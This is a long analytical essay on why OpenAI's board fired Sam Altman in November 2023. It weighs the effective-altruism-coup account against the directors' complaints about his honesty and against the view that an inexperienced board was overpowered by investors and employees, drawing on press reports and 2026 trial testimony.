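Altman had plenty of people to speak for him. Dozens of supporters, some of them OpenAI employees, visited him over the weekend at his house in San Francisco's Russian Hill district, and staff posted heart emojis online in his defence. Armstrong and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, publicly supported him. Both had built their companies with help from Y Combinator, the start-up programme that Altman used to run. In *Sam Altman says Airbnb’s CEO and a ‘legendary’ VC saved OpenAI* (Rogelberg, 2025), Altman credits Chesky and Conway with helping to save the company, and says they stopped him "from making several mistakes". A WhatsApp group of more than a hundred technology leaders, including Mark Zuckerberg, also became very active on the day of the firing. Al-Sibai, who summarised The New York Times' report of the chat for Futurism, suggested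 that the chat may have helped get Altman rehired.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman in The New Yorker in April 2026, and discussed it with the legal news site Lawfare in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). They reported in the magazine that Chris Lehane, a political strategist who was advising Altman, had insisted that effective altruists were behind the firing. They also reported that Altman's camp had been in contact with Swisher. Lehane was in no position to know what the directors had said to each other, so his insistence is better evidence of how the account spread than of whether it was true.

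A 2024 essay on the technology site Disconnect argued that Swisher had helped create a story in which a board full of Altman's rivals had removed him for no legitimate reason. On CNN during the crisis, she called the directors "incompetent" and said they should resign. In her memoir, *Burn Book*, she divided OpenAI into optimists like Altman and doomers like Sutskever, and disclosed that she had known and liked Altman since 2005. The critic accepted that internal division was "surely one factor" in the firing, but objected mainly that she had played down complaints about Altman's conduct.

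Swisher's account focused more on doomers and a conflict over speed and money than on effective altruism (EA), but other writers easily turned it into a story about EA. The Daily Beast's columnist quoted her posts about "profit versus nonprofit" factions at OpenAI, and a few sentences later added the claim that EA ideology motivated the nonprofit side.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, went further than Disconnect. In *OpenAI #12* he dismissed the account as "a false narrative largely spread by Altman's allies" and by people who hate anyone worried about AI. He allowed only that concern about effective altruists may have been among Altman's motives for trying to remove directors. Mowshowitz shares many of the movement's fears about AI, so he had reason to want the account to be false. He is right that allies such as Armstrong and Khosla gave it some of its most memorable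 lines. But journalists with no obvious loyalty to Altman repeated it too, and effective altruists on their own forum were among the first to mention Toner's and McCauley's ties to the movement.

### Objections at the time

Garrison Lovely, a journalist with ties to the movement, wrote the most detailed reply in the week of the firing, *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, published in Obsolete on 22 November. He checked Semafor's claim that three of the six directors had "deep ties" to effective altruism. He agreed about Toner and McCauley, and harshly criticized OpenAI's earlier denial that any director was an effective altruist. For the third, D'Angelo, Semafor had offered only his connections with Dustin Moskovitz and an unsupported statement that he had voiced similar concerns about AI. None of the long-standing effective altruists Lovely asked considered D'Angelo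 one of them. A search of the EA Forum found 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo.

Semafor had also described Sutskever's views on AI as "generally sympathetic to EA". Lovely answered that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking had worried about superintelligent machines too. The same objection applies to the Daily Beast's column, which treats fear of AI as proof of belonging to the movement.

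Lovely had an answer to the charge of unworldliness too. Half of the people who voted to fire Altman, D'Angelo and Sutskever, were senior executives of multibillion-dollar companies they had co-founded. He asked whether the two effective altruists were supposed to have infected the others with their inexperience, and concluded that "primarily blaming EA seems like a stretch". (He also noted that Bankman-Fried had once been Semafor's largest outside investor, which its journalists did not mention when they brought him up.)

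Lovely drew a different lesson from the comparison with FTX. In 2018, effective altruists at Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, tried to force him out for dishonesty and reckless risk-taking. They lacked the power, so they resigned and warned the Centre for Effective Altruism, which kept him on its board until 2019. In Lovely's account, the movement's mistake was to leave a charismatic founder unchecked, and critics were now attacking it because two of its members had tried to check Altman. The parallel depends on whether Altman had misled the board, which Lovely said no outsider yet knew.

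Several journalists objected to the picture of altruists fighting accelerationists, who take their name from "effective accelerationism", a loose online movement that wants technology to develop as fast as possible. *Microsoft Scores Temporary Coup at OpenAI* (2023), in the student newspaper The Gazelle, called "accelerationism vs. altruism" a misguided narrative that was helping to deliver OpenAI's experts to Microsoft. The newspaper's editor, Ethan Fulton, nonetheless thought that many of the directors were effective altruists and that arguments about safety had probably contributed to the crisis. Fulton worried that the episode would discredit all research on AI safety. In December, Quillette's *To Accelerate or Decelerate AI* (2023) attributed the tale of an effective altruist "tribe" to "the more lurid accounts of the affair".

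Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* made the opposite accusation, describing a nonprofit "defanged by a conspiracy of extremely rich people" and a victory for the accelerationists. This account has much the same flaw as the theory it opposes. Investors and employees who stood to lose a fortune had an excellent reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought about how fast technology should advance.

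Fortune (2024) raised a simpler objection in January 2024, writing that Altman and Sutskever had "also paid lip service to EA principles", so the affair could be described as "EA vs. EA". Altman had signed a public statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If Altman and the people who fired him all said that AI might be catastrophic, that belief alone cannot explain why they ended up on opposite sides. Supporters of the EA-coup reading would have to show that the directors held it more sincerely than he did, or drew different conclusions from it about how OpenAI should be run.

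## The directors' own explanation: they could not trust Altman

The directors have said since the day of the firing that they could no longer rely on what Altman told them. A board learns much of what it knows about a company from the chief executive, so a board that cannot believe the chief executive cannot supervise the company, whether it cares most about human extinction or about quarterly profits. If the directors' explanation is right, it hardly matters whether they were more afraid of AI than Altman was.

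In November 2023 the directors offered almost nothing to support this explanation beyond the phrases "not consistently candid" and "lack of transparency". Altman seems to have learned no more than the public did. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026), The Verge's live blog of a later trial, summarises his recollection of the call in which the directors dismissed him. He recalled that they repeated the line about candour and would not explain their reasons. When he warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, they said it was too late to stop it.

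Toner later said the directors had told almost nobody except their lawyers beforehand because they were sure that Altman would do everything he could to undermine them as soon as he suspected something. After the settlement, she kept quiet on advice because the investigation was still under way. These reasons don't cover the five days between the firing and the settlement, when the directors most needed to persuade OpenAI's staff. Anyone who suspects that the complaint about candour was a pretext can fairly ask why four people with a good case did not make it then.

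### What Toner and McCauley said in May 2024

The investigation ended in March 2024. On 26 May, The Economist published an essay by Toner and McCauley (2024), *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, which mainly argued for regulation. They had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" that OpenAI could show how a company might govern itself responsibly, but had come to believe that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". According to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024), they stood by the dismissal and cited the board's duty to "provide independent oversight" and protect OpenAI's public-interest mission. They also thought that Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff were bad signs.

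The essay could lend some support to the EA-coup reading, because it places the firing within a larger argument about profit and the risks of AI. But OpenAI had given its directors the job of protecting the mission, and neither director wrote that Altman had to go because he was moving too fast.

Toner was much more specific two days later on The TED AI Show, a podcast. In a post that Fortune (2024) reproduces, she called it her first long interview since the investigation had closed. She said Altman had for years made the board's work difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She said she could not share every example, but she gave several.

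The best-known example concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 without telling the board in advance. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", Toner said. She said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies, while he "constantly" claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. The other directors needed to know whether he had a financial stake because OpenAI limited how many directors could have one. She also accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes.

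Toner's last example was about her own board seat. In October 2023 she published the paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, and Altman disliked it. She said he then "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board. By her account, this happened late that month, when the directors were already seriously discussing firing him, and the paper's content had nothing to do with their decision.

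Toner said Altman could always find an innocent explanation for any one of these incidents. But in October two executives also began telling the directors about experiences with Altman that they had not felt comfortable sharing before. The executives said they could not trust him, described a toxic atmosphere, and used the phrase "psychological abuse". They did not think he was the right person to lead OpenAI to AGI, and saw no point in giving him feedback because they did not believe he would change. They sent the directors screenshots and other documentation of times when, in their view, he had lied or manipulated people.

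The directors discussed all this for several weeks. Toner said all four who voted to fire him had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". She did not name the executives, but going by later testimony they were probably Sutskever and Murati. She complained that they had since tried to play down what they had said.

Toner also responded to the point that nearly all of OpenAI's employees had wanted Altman back. She said those who had had bad experiences with him were afraid he would retaliate if they spoke up and he then returned. Her explanation is hard to test, because employees could have signed a letter supporting him out of either fear or loyalty.

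Her claims about Altman's earlier career were weaker. She said that Y Combinator had fired him, and that managers at Loopt, his first company, had twice asked its board to fire him. Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, had told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that "it would be wrong to use the word 'fired'". Graham said Y Combinator had asked Altman to choose between running it and running OpenAI.

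### The new board's reply

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board in the settlement, answered in The Economist within days. They agreed that AI needs effective regulation but did not accept the two women's claims about OpenAI. They cited the WilmerHale review, which they said had rejected the idea that a concern about AI safety made it necessary to replace Altman. In six months of almost daily contact with the company, they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". They regretted that Toner kept returning to matters the review had already examined. (Summers left the board in November 2025, after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, as Metz (2025) reported in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*.)

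Taylor and Summers had a good point about ChatGPT. They wrote that OpenAI had released it as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Hardly anyone expected it to become famous. The Atlantic reported that some employees had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. A chief executive might have left such a launch off the board's agenda without meaning to hide anything.

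The rest of the reply is less persuasive. Altman's openness with Taylor and Summers in early 2024 is poor evidence of how he had treated their predecessors, because he had just lost his job for a few days over the same complaint. Taylor and Summers also did not deny that he had failed to tell the old board about the fund or that he had misled directors about Toner.

OpenAI said that Altman had no financial interest in the fund, and that putting it in his name was the quickest way to get started and was always meant to be temporary. He gave up ownership by April 2024. If OpenAI's account is correct, he made no money from the arrangement, but he may still not have told the directors about it.

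In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, defended Toner against accusations that she had wanted to destroy OpenAI. He pointed out that the directors had given up their seats and let Altman return once nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, whereas people who were happy to see the company collapse would have held out. This is a reasonable inference, although it is better evidence of what the directors wanted on 21 November than of why they had acted on the 17th.

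### Musk v. Altman

Most of the sworn evidence about the firing comes from Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, though the suit was not about the firing. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million in its early years, argued that the defendants had abandoned OpenAI's charitable purpose to make money. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay $150 billion in damages to OpenAI's charitable arm. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that he also asked the court to undo the 2025 reorganisation and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. OpenAI replied that Musk was trying to damage a competitor to his own AI company, xAI.

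The firing had little to do with Musk's donations. His lawyers brought up the firing mainly to persuade the jury that Altman was untrustworthy. Lopatto, covering the trial for The Verge, wrote that this increasingly seemed to be "the only thing happening here". The lawyers had questioned Toner, McCauley, Murati and others under oath in 2025. Parts of those depositions were released before the trial (The Verge, 2026), and jurors in Oakland, California, watched recorded excerpts in May 2026.

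Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026. WMOT (2026) reported that the nine jurors took less than two hours to agree unanimously that he had sued too late. Their finding was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and threw out the case. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, explained that Musk had three years to sue and that the jury had not ruled on the merits. According to The Decoder, the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict therefore does not settle whether Altman was honest with his board.

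### The testimony of Toner and McCauley

Toner gave much the same account under oath as she had on the podcast. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) quotes her testimony: "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior,' so no one single cause." The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. She said the starting point was an approach from Sutskever, who also set out his concerns in memos to the independent directors.

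She also said that the lack of warning before ChatGPT's launch had not surprised her, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She took this as a sign that Altman did not want to help the board supervise him. This is a better argument than the one about Twitter, because it does not depend on anyone having foreseen how popular ChatGPT would be.

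Shivon Zilis, a director until early 2023, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the launch. She had also been uneasy about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. OpenAI's lawyer also mocked her for remembering messages in court that she had not recalled in her deposition. But she had left the board months before the firing, so she was not defending a decision she had helped make.

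The testimony also clarified the dispute over Toner's seat. According to Field and Lopatto (2026), also in The Verge's live blog, Altman had told Sutskever that another board member thought Toner should resign, but that board member said she had never said so. She was presumably McCauley, the only other woman on the board. The Wall Street Journal had reported a milder version, in which directors compared notes and decided that Altman had left a "misleading perception" of a colleague's view. Sutskever himself had at one point wanted Toner removed, so Altman did not invent all of the discontent with her. Still, this is the most concrete of Toner's charges, because it concerns a specific statement attributed to a colleague who could confirm or deny it.

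OpenAI's lawyers had more success challenging how the directors reached their decision. Under questioning, Toner confirmed that neither Altman nor Brockman had been able to give his side, and that the directors had not looked at either man's personnel file. They had not consulted Microsoft or any other investor. The directors had been warned, largely by people with grievances, that Altman lied, and they never put the specific accusations to him. The accusations could still be true, but some may have had better explanations than the directors knew.

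McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), a Californian local news site. She said these included Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and what senior leaders were telling the directors. She also said his behaviour had led to "repeated crisis events". "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

McCauley also described a harm that Toner had mentioned only in passing. She said the directors were hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people at OpenAI had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty, until there was "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit" (quoted by Field and Lopatto). If she was right, a better relationship between Altman and the board would not have been enough, because the board could no longer be sure that anyone else in the company was telling it the truth. But she was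 passing on what others had told her, and the reports of her testimony give no example of an employee who lied.

David Schizer, the Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, said that a nonprofit board should not accept a chief executive's failure to give it complete and reliable information. Musk was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was answering hypothetical questions that assumed Musk's version of the facts. But his general point is hard to dispute, and it supports the directors' claim that an ordinary board could have had the same objection.

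### Murati's testimony

Mira Murati is in some ways the most valuable witness to Altman's conduct. As chief technology officer she worked with him daily, and she has no known ties to effective altruism. She also wanted him back. In the testimony that Khaleej Times quotes, her worry was that Altman would tell one colleague one thing and the next "completely the opposite". She accused him of "creating chaos", of setting executives against one another and of undermining her in her job. (Bloomberg Government has her saying that it was Musk who created chaos, but Khaleej Times' version fits the rest of her testimony much better.)

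Murati also testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal department had excused a new model from review by the Deployment Safety Board, OpenAI's internal panel for approving releases (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

But Murati did not think the directors should have fired him. She had pressed them for a fuller justification, and testified that they "had not followed a process that could be trusted". She said that with Altman gone, OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". If she was one of the two executives whom Toner described, their accounts are hard to reconcile, because Toner remembered both executives saying that Altman was the wrong person to lead the company and would not change. Murati may have softened her view once she saw the consequences, or the directors may have taken a complaint as a call to fire him.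 Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, thought Murati's documents mostly made her own story more confusing.

According to Robertson and colleagues, she continued to complain after Altman's return that he was slow to make decisions, avoided controversial ones altogether, and told people what they wanted to hear. These complaints don't necessarily imply calculated deceit, since someone who hates to disappoint people may tell two colleagues opposite things without any larger plan. But a board still could not rely on what that person said.

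### Altman's answers

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, opened the cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman said he thought so. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he added a little later. Asked whether people he had done business with had called him a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that."

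Molo then named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had all testified that Altman had lied to or misled them. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying, and insisted that the reason was miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Lopatto and Field quote him as saying, "I feel badly for the misunderstandings". The firing had made him very angry, and he said he had agreed to come back only if the old board left and a new one arrived that "would work with me".

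A "breakdown in trust" is close to what the directors had been saying. Both sides agree that Altman had lost the directors' trust, but disagree about whether he deserved to.

Altman answered one of Toner's examples in detail, saying he had never received any money from the startup fund. He said he had controlled it temporarily because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI shares, and putting anyone else in charge would have had "adverse tax consequences". In 2024 OpenAI had instead stressed speed and convenience. Both explanations can be true, but neither addresses the complaint that he had withheld information from the directors.

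He also confirmed that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, which invested in it. Molo contrasted this with Altman's 2023 statement to the US Senate that he had no equity in the company. A small indirect holding would have given Altman little reason to favour profit over the mission. But he left out a fact that his listeners would probably have wanted to know, which is close to what the directors accused him of.

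At other times, Altman has said that he does not remember. Farrow and Marantz reported in their New Yorker investigation that he told Murati during the crisis that his side was doing opposition research on her and on the people behind his removal. Altman said he did not recall this. Tech Brew reported that his lawyers complained to the court that Molo had used the cross-examination for "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". They had a point about the method, since Molo spent more than ten minutes listing people who had called Altman dishonest, until the judge told him to move on.

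### How well the accounts agree

The directors have made the same complaint from the beginning. In 2023 they said Altman was "not consistently candid," in 2024 they gave examples, and in sworn testimony they described "a pattern of behavior." Toner and McCauley never replaced this complaint with a disagreement about how fast OpenAI should go. This is evidence against the idea that they made up the complaint after the firing went wrong. But the original phrase was vague enough to fit almost any example they chose later, and the screenshots they saw in October 2023 would be better evidence than their descriptions of them.

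The agreement between Toner and McCauley is weaker evidence than it seems, because they have worked on their account together. McCauley told the court that she had joined the board "cautiously optimistic", the same words the two had used in The Economist. Both also lost their board seats and much of their standing over the firing, so they have a strong reason to show that it was justified.

Murati's support is stronger evidence. By 2026 she was running her own AI company and could gain from Altman's embarrassment, but she had also worked for his return and had no reason to make the directors look good. Sutskever regretted his vote but confirmed in court that he had written of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". Anyone who believes the complaint about honesty was only a cover for effective altruist beliefs has to explain why Murati and Sutskever also made it.

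Altman has more to lose than any of them, because OpenAI is valued at $852 billion and is preparing to go public. Taylor and Summers had already staked their reputations on him when they wrote their reply. Musk's lawyers had their own purposes in choosing which parts of the depositions to show the jury, although OpenAI's lawyers could question the same witnesses.

Altman's dishonesty, or what his colleagues took for it, was therefore probably a genuine reason for the firing, but it is less clear that it was a sufficient one. Murati had many of the same complaints as the directors and still thought OpenAI was better off with Altman in charge. The difference may be that overseeing him was the directors' job and not hers. McCauley suggested another reason when she testified that the board's doubts had grown at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". A director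 who believed that would have been less willing to give Altman another chance.

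## The case that an inexperienced board and investor power explain it

People who favour the governance-failure explanation think OpenAI's board failed mostly because it handled Altman's dismissal badly, even if it had good reasons for it. They say the directors did not know how to remove a popular founder, and that even a more skilful board might have lost because investors and employees stood to lose so much money if Altman left. These two claims need to be tested separately, because better preparation might have corrected the directors' mistakes but would not have ended OpenAI's dependence on investors to pay for its computers.

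### A rushed process

Sutskever, one of the four directors who voted for the firing, criticized the board under oath in October 2025. When OpenAI's lawyer asked what he thought of the process, he said it was "rushed" because "the board was inexperienced", and when asked in what, he said "in board matters".

Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he was not a disinterested witness. But his testimony was also unflattering to himself. The independent directors had asked him for screenshots to support his complaints, and he sent them a 52-page memo about Altman. Most or perhaps all of the screenshots came from Murati. He wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He also wrote that the payments company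 Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, and never asked Brockman. "It didn't occur to me," he testified. He suggested colleagues for the directors to interview, but did not know whether anyone had followed this up. Looking back, he thought second-hand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation".

The directors had few better ways to learn what went on inside the company. Karen Hao describes the problem in *Empire of AI*, which draws on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, including over 90 current or former OpenAI executives and employees. According to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article about the book in the magazine China Entrepreneur (中国企业家杂志), the board relied largely on Altman's own reports and on people each director happened to know. Employees had once been able to meet directors during regular office hours, but the pandemic interrupted these.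 This helps explain why the board relied so heavily on two unhappy executives, though it also gave the directors good reason to check what the two said.

D'Angelo was an experienced executive who had sat on another company's board, so "inexperienced" is not quite fair to all four directors. The directors also considered milder measures. By Hao's account, Toner proposed giving Altman specific targets and reviewing his progress after 12 months. Sutskever replied that Altman would meet the targets and the underlying problems would remain. For a time they discussed removing only Brockman from the board.

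The board's worst mistake was probably misjudging how other people would react. Its members thought OpenAI could carry on without Altman because Murati already ran much of its daily work, and they expected the company's reputation to attract a strong successor. On the evening of 16 November they told Murati of their decision by video and asked her to take over. Hao writes that Murati accepted and was confident she could explain the change to the other executives and to Microsoft. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the employees to "feel strongly either way".

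Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the trial in May 2026 that a director should have contacted him before the firing, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and strategic partner. "It was amateur city, as far as I was concerned," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The directors had no legal duty to ask him. But Microsoft supplied the computing power on which OpenAI ran, and the directors gave Nadella no time to hear their side before he had to reassure his own customers.

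### Secrecy and silence

Like Toner, Sutskever feared what Altman would do if he found out about the board's plan. He testified that he sent his memo only to the independent directors because if Altman learned of their discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever used a form of disappearing email in case the memo leaked.

The directors were right to expect a fight. Just over a day after the firing, Fortune (2023) reported a "pressure campaign from angry OpenAI investors" that might put Altman back in charge. But secrecy only delayed the fight until after the announcement, when the directors needed allies and had done almost nothing to find any.

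The directors' silence after the announcement is harder to defend. The legal advice that Toner cited came only after the settlement. In 2025 Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, gave another reason, which Mowshowitz discusses in his newsletter. The directors felt they could not reveal how much of their information had come from Murati, because she was about to become interim chief executive and Altman could punish her if he returned. Mowshowitz accepts this as a partial explanation, but points out that it does not explain why the directors did not tell Murati herself their reasons.

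Protecting Murati doesn't explain why the directors gave no examples at all. Without exposing her, they could have cited ChatGPT's launch, the startup fund or the opinion Altman had attributed to McCauley. They had discussed the firing for weeks, long enough to write a page of examples and have a lawyer check it.

About two hours after the announcement, OpenAI held a meeting of the whole company. Murati, one of the board's main sources, read out an employee's question about whether a specific incident had led to the decision. Sutskever, the director who had passed on her evidence, answered that he could not go into details.

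Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors either, and that he thought there might have been some "jealousies". In California Insider's slightly different account of the same testimony, board members did give reasons, including a "consistent pattern of lying" and concerns about safety protocols, but Nadella found them unconvincing. Perhaps the directors made general accusations and he wanted specifics.

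### Why almost everyone signed

Altman's popularity was one reason 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed the letter, but many of them also had a great deal of money at stake.

When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, most employees signed new contracts that included equity. Because OpenAI was private, they had to wait for the company to arrange a buyer before they could sell. By November 2023 it had found one, Thrive Capital, at the $86 billion valuation. Thrive had agreed to that price when Altman was in charge and the researchers were in place, and had little reason to pay it now that the company was losing both. Even an employee with no opinion about Altman's honesty therefore had a strong financial reason to want him back.

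Microsoft then made it much safer for OpenAI's employees to threaten to resign. Documents produced at the trial show that by Saturday 18 November Nadella had lawyers preparing the paperwork for a new company to house Altman's team. He testified that he didn't want the team to start a separate business and didn't want to lose employees to recruiters. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. According to the employees' letter, Microsoft had assured them by Monday that it had jobs for all of them.

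A threat of mass resignation is usually weak because each person who makes it risks ending up unemployed while colleagues stay. Microsoft's offer of jobs removed most of that risk. Many employees would presumably still have preferred to stay at OpenAI, with Altman back and the share sale completed, and signing the letter helped them press for that. Nobody knows how many would have left if that failed.

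Employees also faced pressure from colleagues. Many had joined the online campaign for Altman by posting "OpenAI is nothing without its people". McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup," according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Toner said on The TED AI Show that employees were hearing of only two possibilities: Altman's immediate return under a new board, or the destruction of the company. Murati's name was first on the letter. As signatures accumulated through Monday, those who had not signed became a smaller and more conspicuous group, with only 23 left by the end.

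The employees may still have been sincere. Many admired Altman, and nobody had given them a reason for the firing, so they could reasonably have been angry whatever their shares were worth. But the number of signatures doesn't separate those who signed out of loyalty or anger from those who signed out of financial interest or fear of standing out. It is good evidence that the board had lost the employees' support, but it reveals little about what they thought of Altman's honesty.

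### Murati and Sutskever change sides

In a September 2022 document described by Field, Murati complained to Altman that constant panic about projects and people "generates chaos and churn". Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's later concerns had materially advanced the directors' own. Yet within two days of becoming interim chief executive, Murati was trying to rehire Altman.

Toner called Murati "remarkably passive" after the firing and said she was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow." She said Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the firing. By Toner's account, Murati did not want to remain interim chief executive unless the directors could "legitimize" their decision, and did not understand that her own support would have done that.

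Toner's criticism is partly unfair. The directors hoped Murati would defend their decision, but they had barely explained it to her and were keeping quiet to protect her as a source. She and the directors were each waiting for the other to speak first. The directors do seem to have explained themselves eventually, because early on Monday Murati texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons". By then they had already chosen Emmett Shear to replace her.

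Murati says she acted to prevent a collapse. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on her appearance at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, says she moved quickly once she realised the decision might be catastrophic for the company. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* reports her saying that OpenAI would have "imploded" without her. This account, given in hindsight, flatters her, but her messages at the time support it. On the Monday morning she asked Nadella for a public statement that would bring the team together, because it was important not to "lose researchers to Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk).

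She was less open about her earlier role. Fortune (2024) noted that she had denied a New York Times report that she complained to the board about Altman's management. In her deposition, she said her criticisms were "completely management related". If so, she may never have wanted him dismissed, and the directors may have mistaken her frustration with him for support for removing him.

Sutskever's reversal was more surprising, because he had thought dismissal appropriate when he sent his memo. When he signed the letter, he wrote that he had "never intended to harm OpenAI" and would do everything he could to reunite it. Money is an obvious possible motive for him too, but he testified that he had not worried about losing his equity that weekend.

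A meeting between the board and the executives offers a better explanation. The executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, even more directly than he could reproduce, that it would be consistent. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but that at that moment his answer was "definitely" no. He had wanted OpenAI to continue without Altman, but once he believed that was impossible, he supported Altman's return.

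Toner's answer is a defensible reading of the Charter and its duty to humanity, but it was a disastrous thing to tell frightened executives in the middle of a negotiation. Employees cited it against the board in their letter.

Murati had warned Altman overnight that the letter "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Sutskever's signature changed her mind. She messaged Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that they were close to getting the board to resign. When Scott asked whether it was for real this time, she replied, "It seems so. Ilya signed our petition." The resignations took until late the next day.

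### Authority without a company

The three directors who still opposed Altman kept all their formal authority. Schizer, Musk's expert witness, testified that a board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Their authority let them choose who would run the legal entity, but they could not make anyone work there or fund it.

OpenAI could not survive long without new money. A former employee described it to Newton that weekend as "a money incinerator". Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, published on the Monday, explained how this had changed the balance of power. Microsoft got few formal rights for its first $1 billion, but each larger model and round of hiring made OpenAI more dependent on the next investment. If the directors slowed the commercial side, OpenAI could no longer afford its researchers or computers.

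OpenAI's collapse would also have hurt Microsoft less than Microsoft's withdrawal would have hurt OpenAI. Nadella testified that "we have agency" and that the technology would not vanish if OpenAI imploded, because Microsoft would still have its own position in it.

The employees' threat to move to Microsoft was especially effective against directors who cared about safety. If the directors held out, the same researchers would probably keep building the same kind of AI at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board with a duty to humanity would oversee them. If the directors gave in, OpenAI would at least keep its structure, and they could bargain over the new board and an investigation. A director could therefore have given in out of concern for the mission alone or for the company alone.

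Commentators disagree about whether a more capable board would have won. Newton thought the board was "never going to win a fight" with Altman, even with better communication, because ChatGPT's success had made the nonprofit an afterthought for most employees. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI could easily have moved on under another chief executive if events had gone differently. He argues that Altman won because his opponents handled the conflict badly, and that Altman had himself made a serious error by letting three allies leave the board without replacing them.

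The directors had their best chance on Friday, when Murati had accepted the job, Microsoft had made no offer and employees had not yet written their letter. A few concrete examples might have kept Murati and some of the senior researchers on their side, and a call to Nadella might have given the directors more time, which could have led to a better settlement. These steps would not have saved the share sale or found OpenAI another source of money, so an outright win still looks unlikely.

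### What the failure says about the motive

In *Empire of AI*, Hao emphasizes how few people were involved more than the board's mistakes. She interprets the episode as a power struggle within a tiny Silicon Valley elite whose members shared strong beliefs about how much advanced AI would matter but disagreed about who should control it. On this interpretation, Altman and his allies had grand beliefs about AI too, so effective altruists were not outsiders bringing ideology into an ordinary company.

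Hao's interpretation helps explain why neither side would compromise. Someone who expects AGI to transform the world will not treat the choice of OpenAI's chief executive as routine. But her interviews support her account of events better than they support this interpretation, which is also too broad to explain why the four directors acted when they did.

The rest of the governance-failure reading also leaves the motive for the firing unexplained. Investors opposed the firing, so their power cannot have caused it. Inexperience explains why the directors neglected to consult Microsoft or prepare a statement, but not why they wanted to dismiss Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account, separates the directors' growing distrust of Altman from their later failure to persuade executives and employees that he should go. Mowshowitz complains that mocking the directors'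 incompetence distracts people from whether their accusations were true, and he is right that a badly handled dismissal can still be justified.

The board's incompetence also doesn't count against the EA-coup reading. Understanding AI's article combined the two, assuming that all four directors believed they were protecting humanity from future AI and attributing their defeat to a lack of support among the staff. That explanation of their defeat would fit equally well if they had acted on their stated complaint about Altman's honesty.

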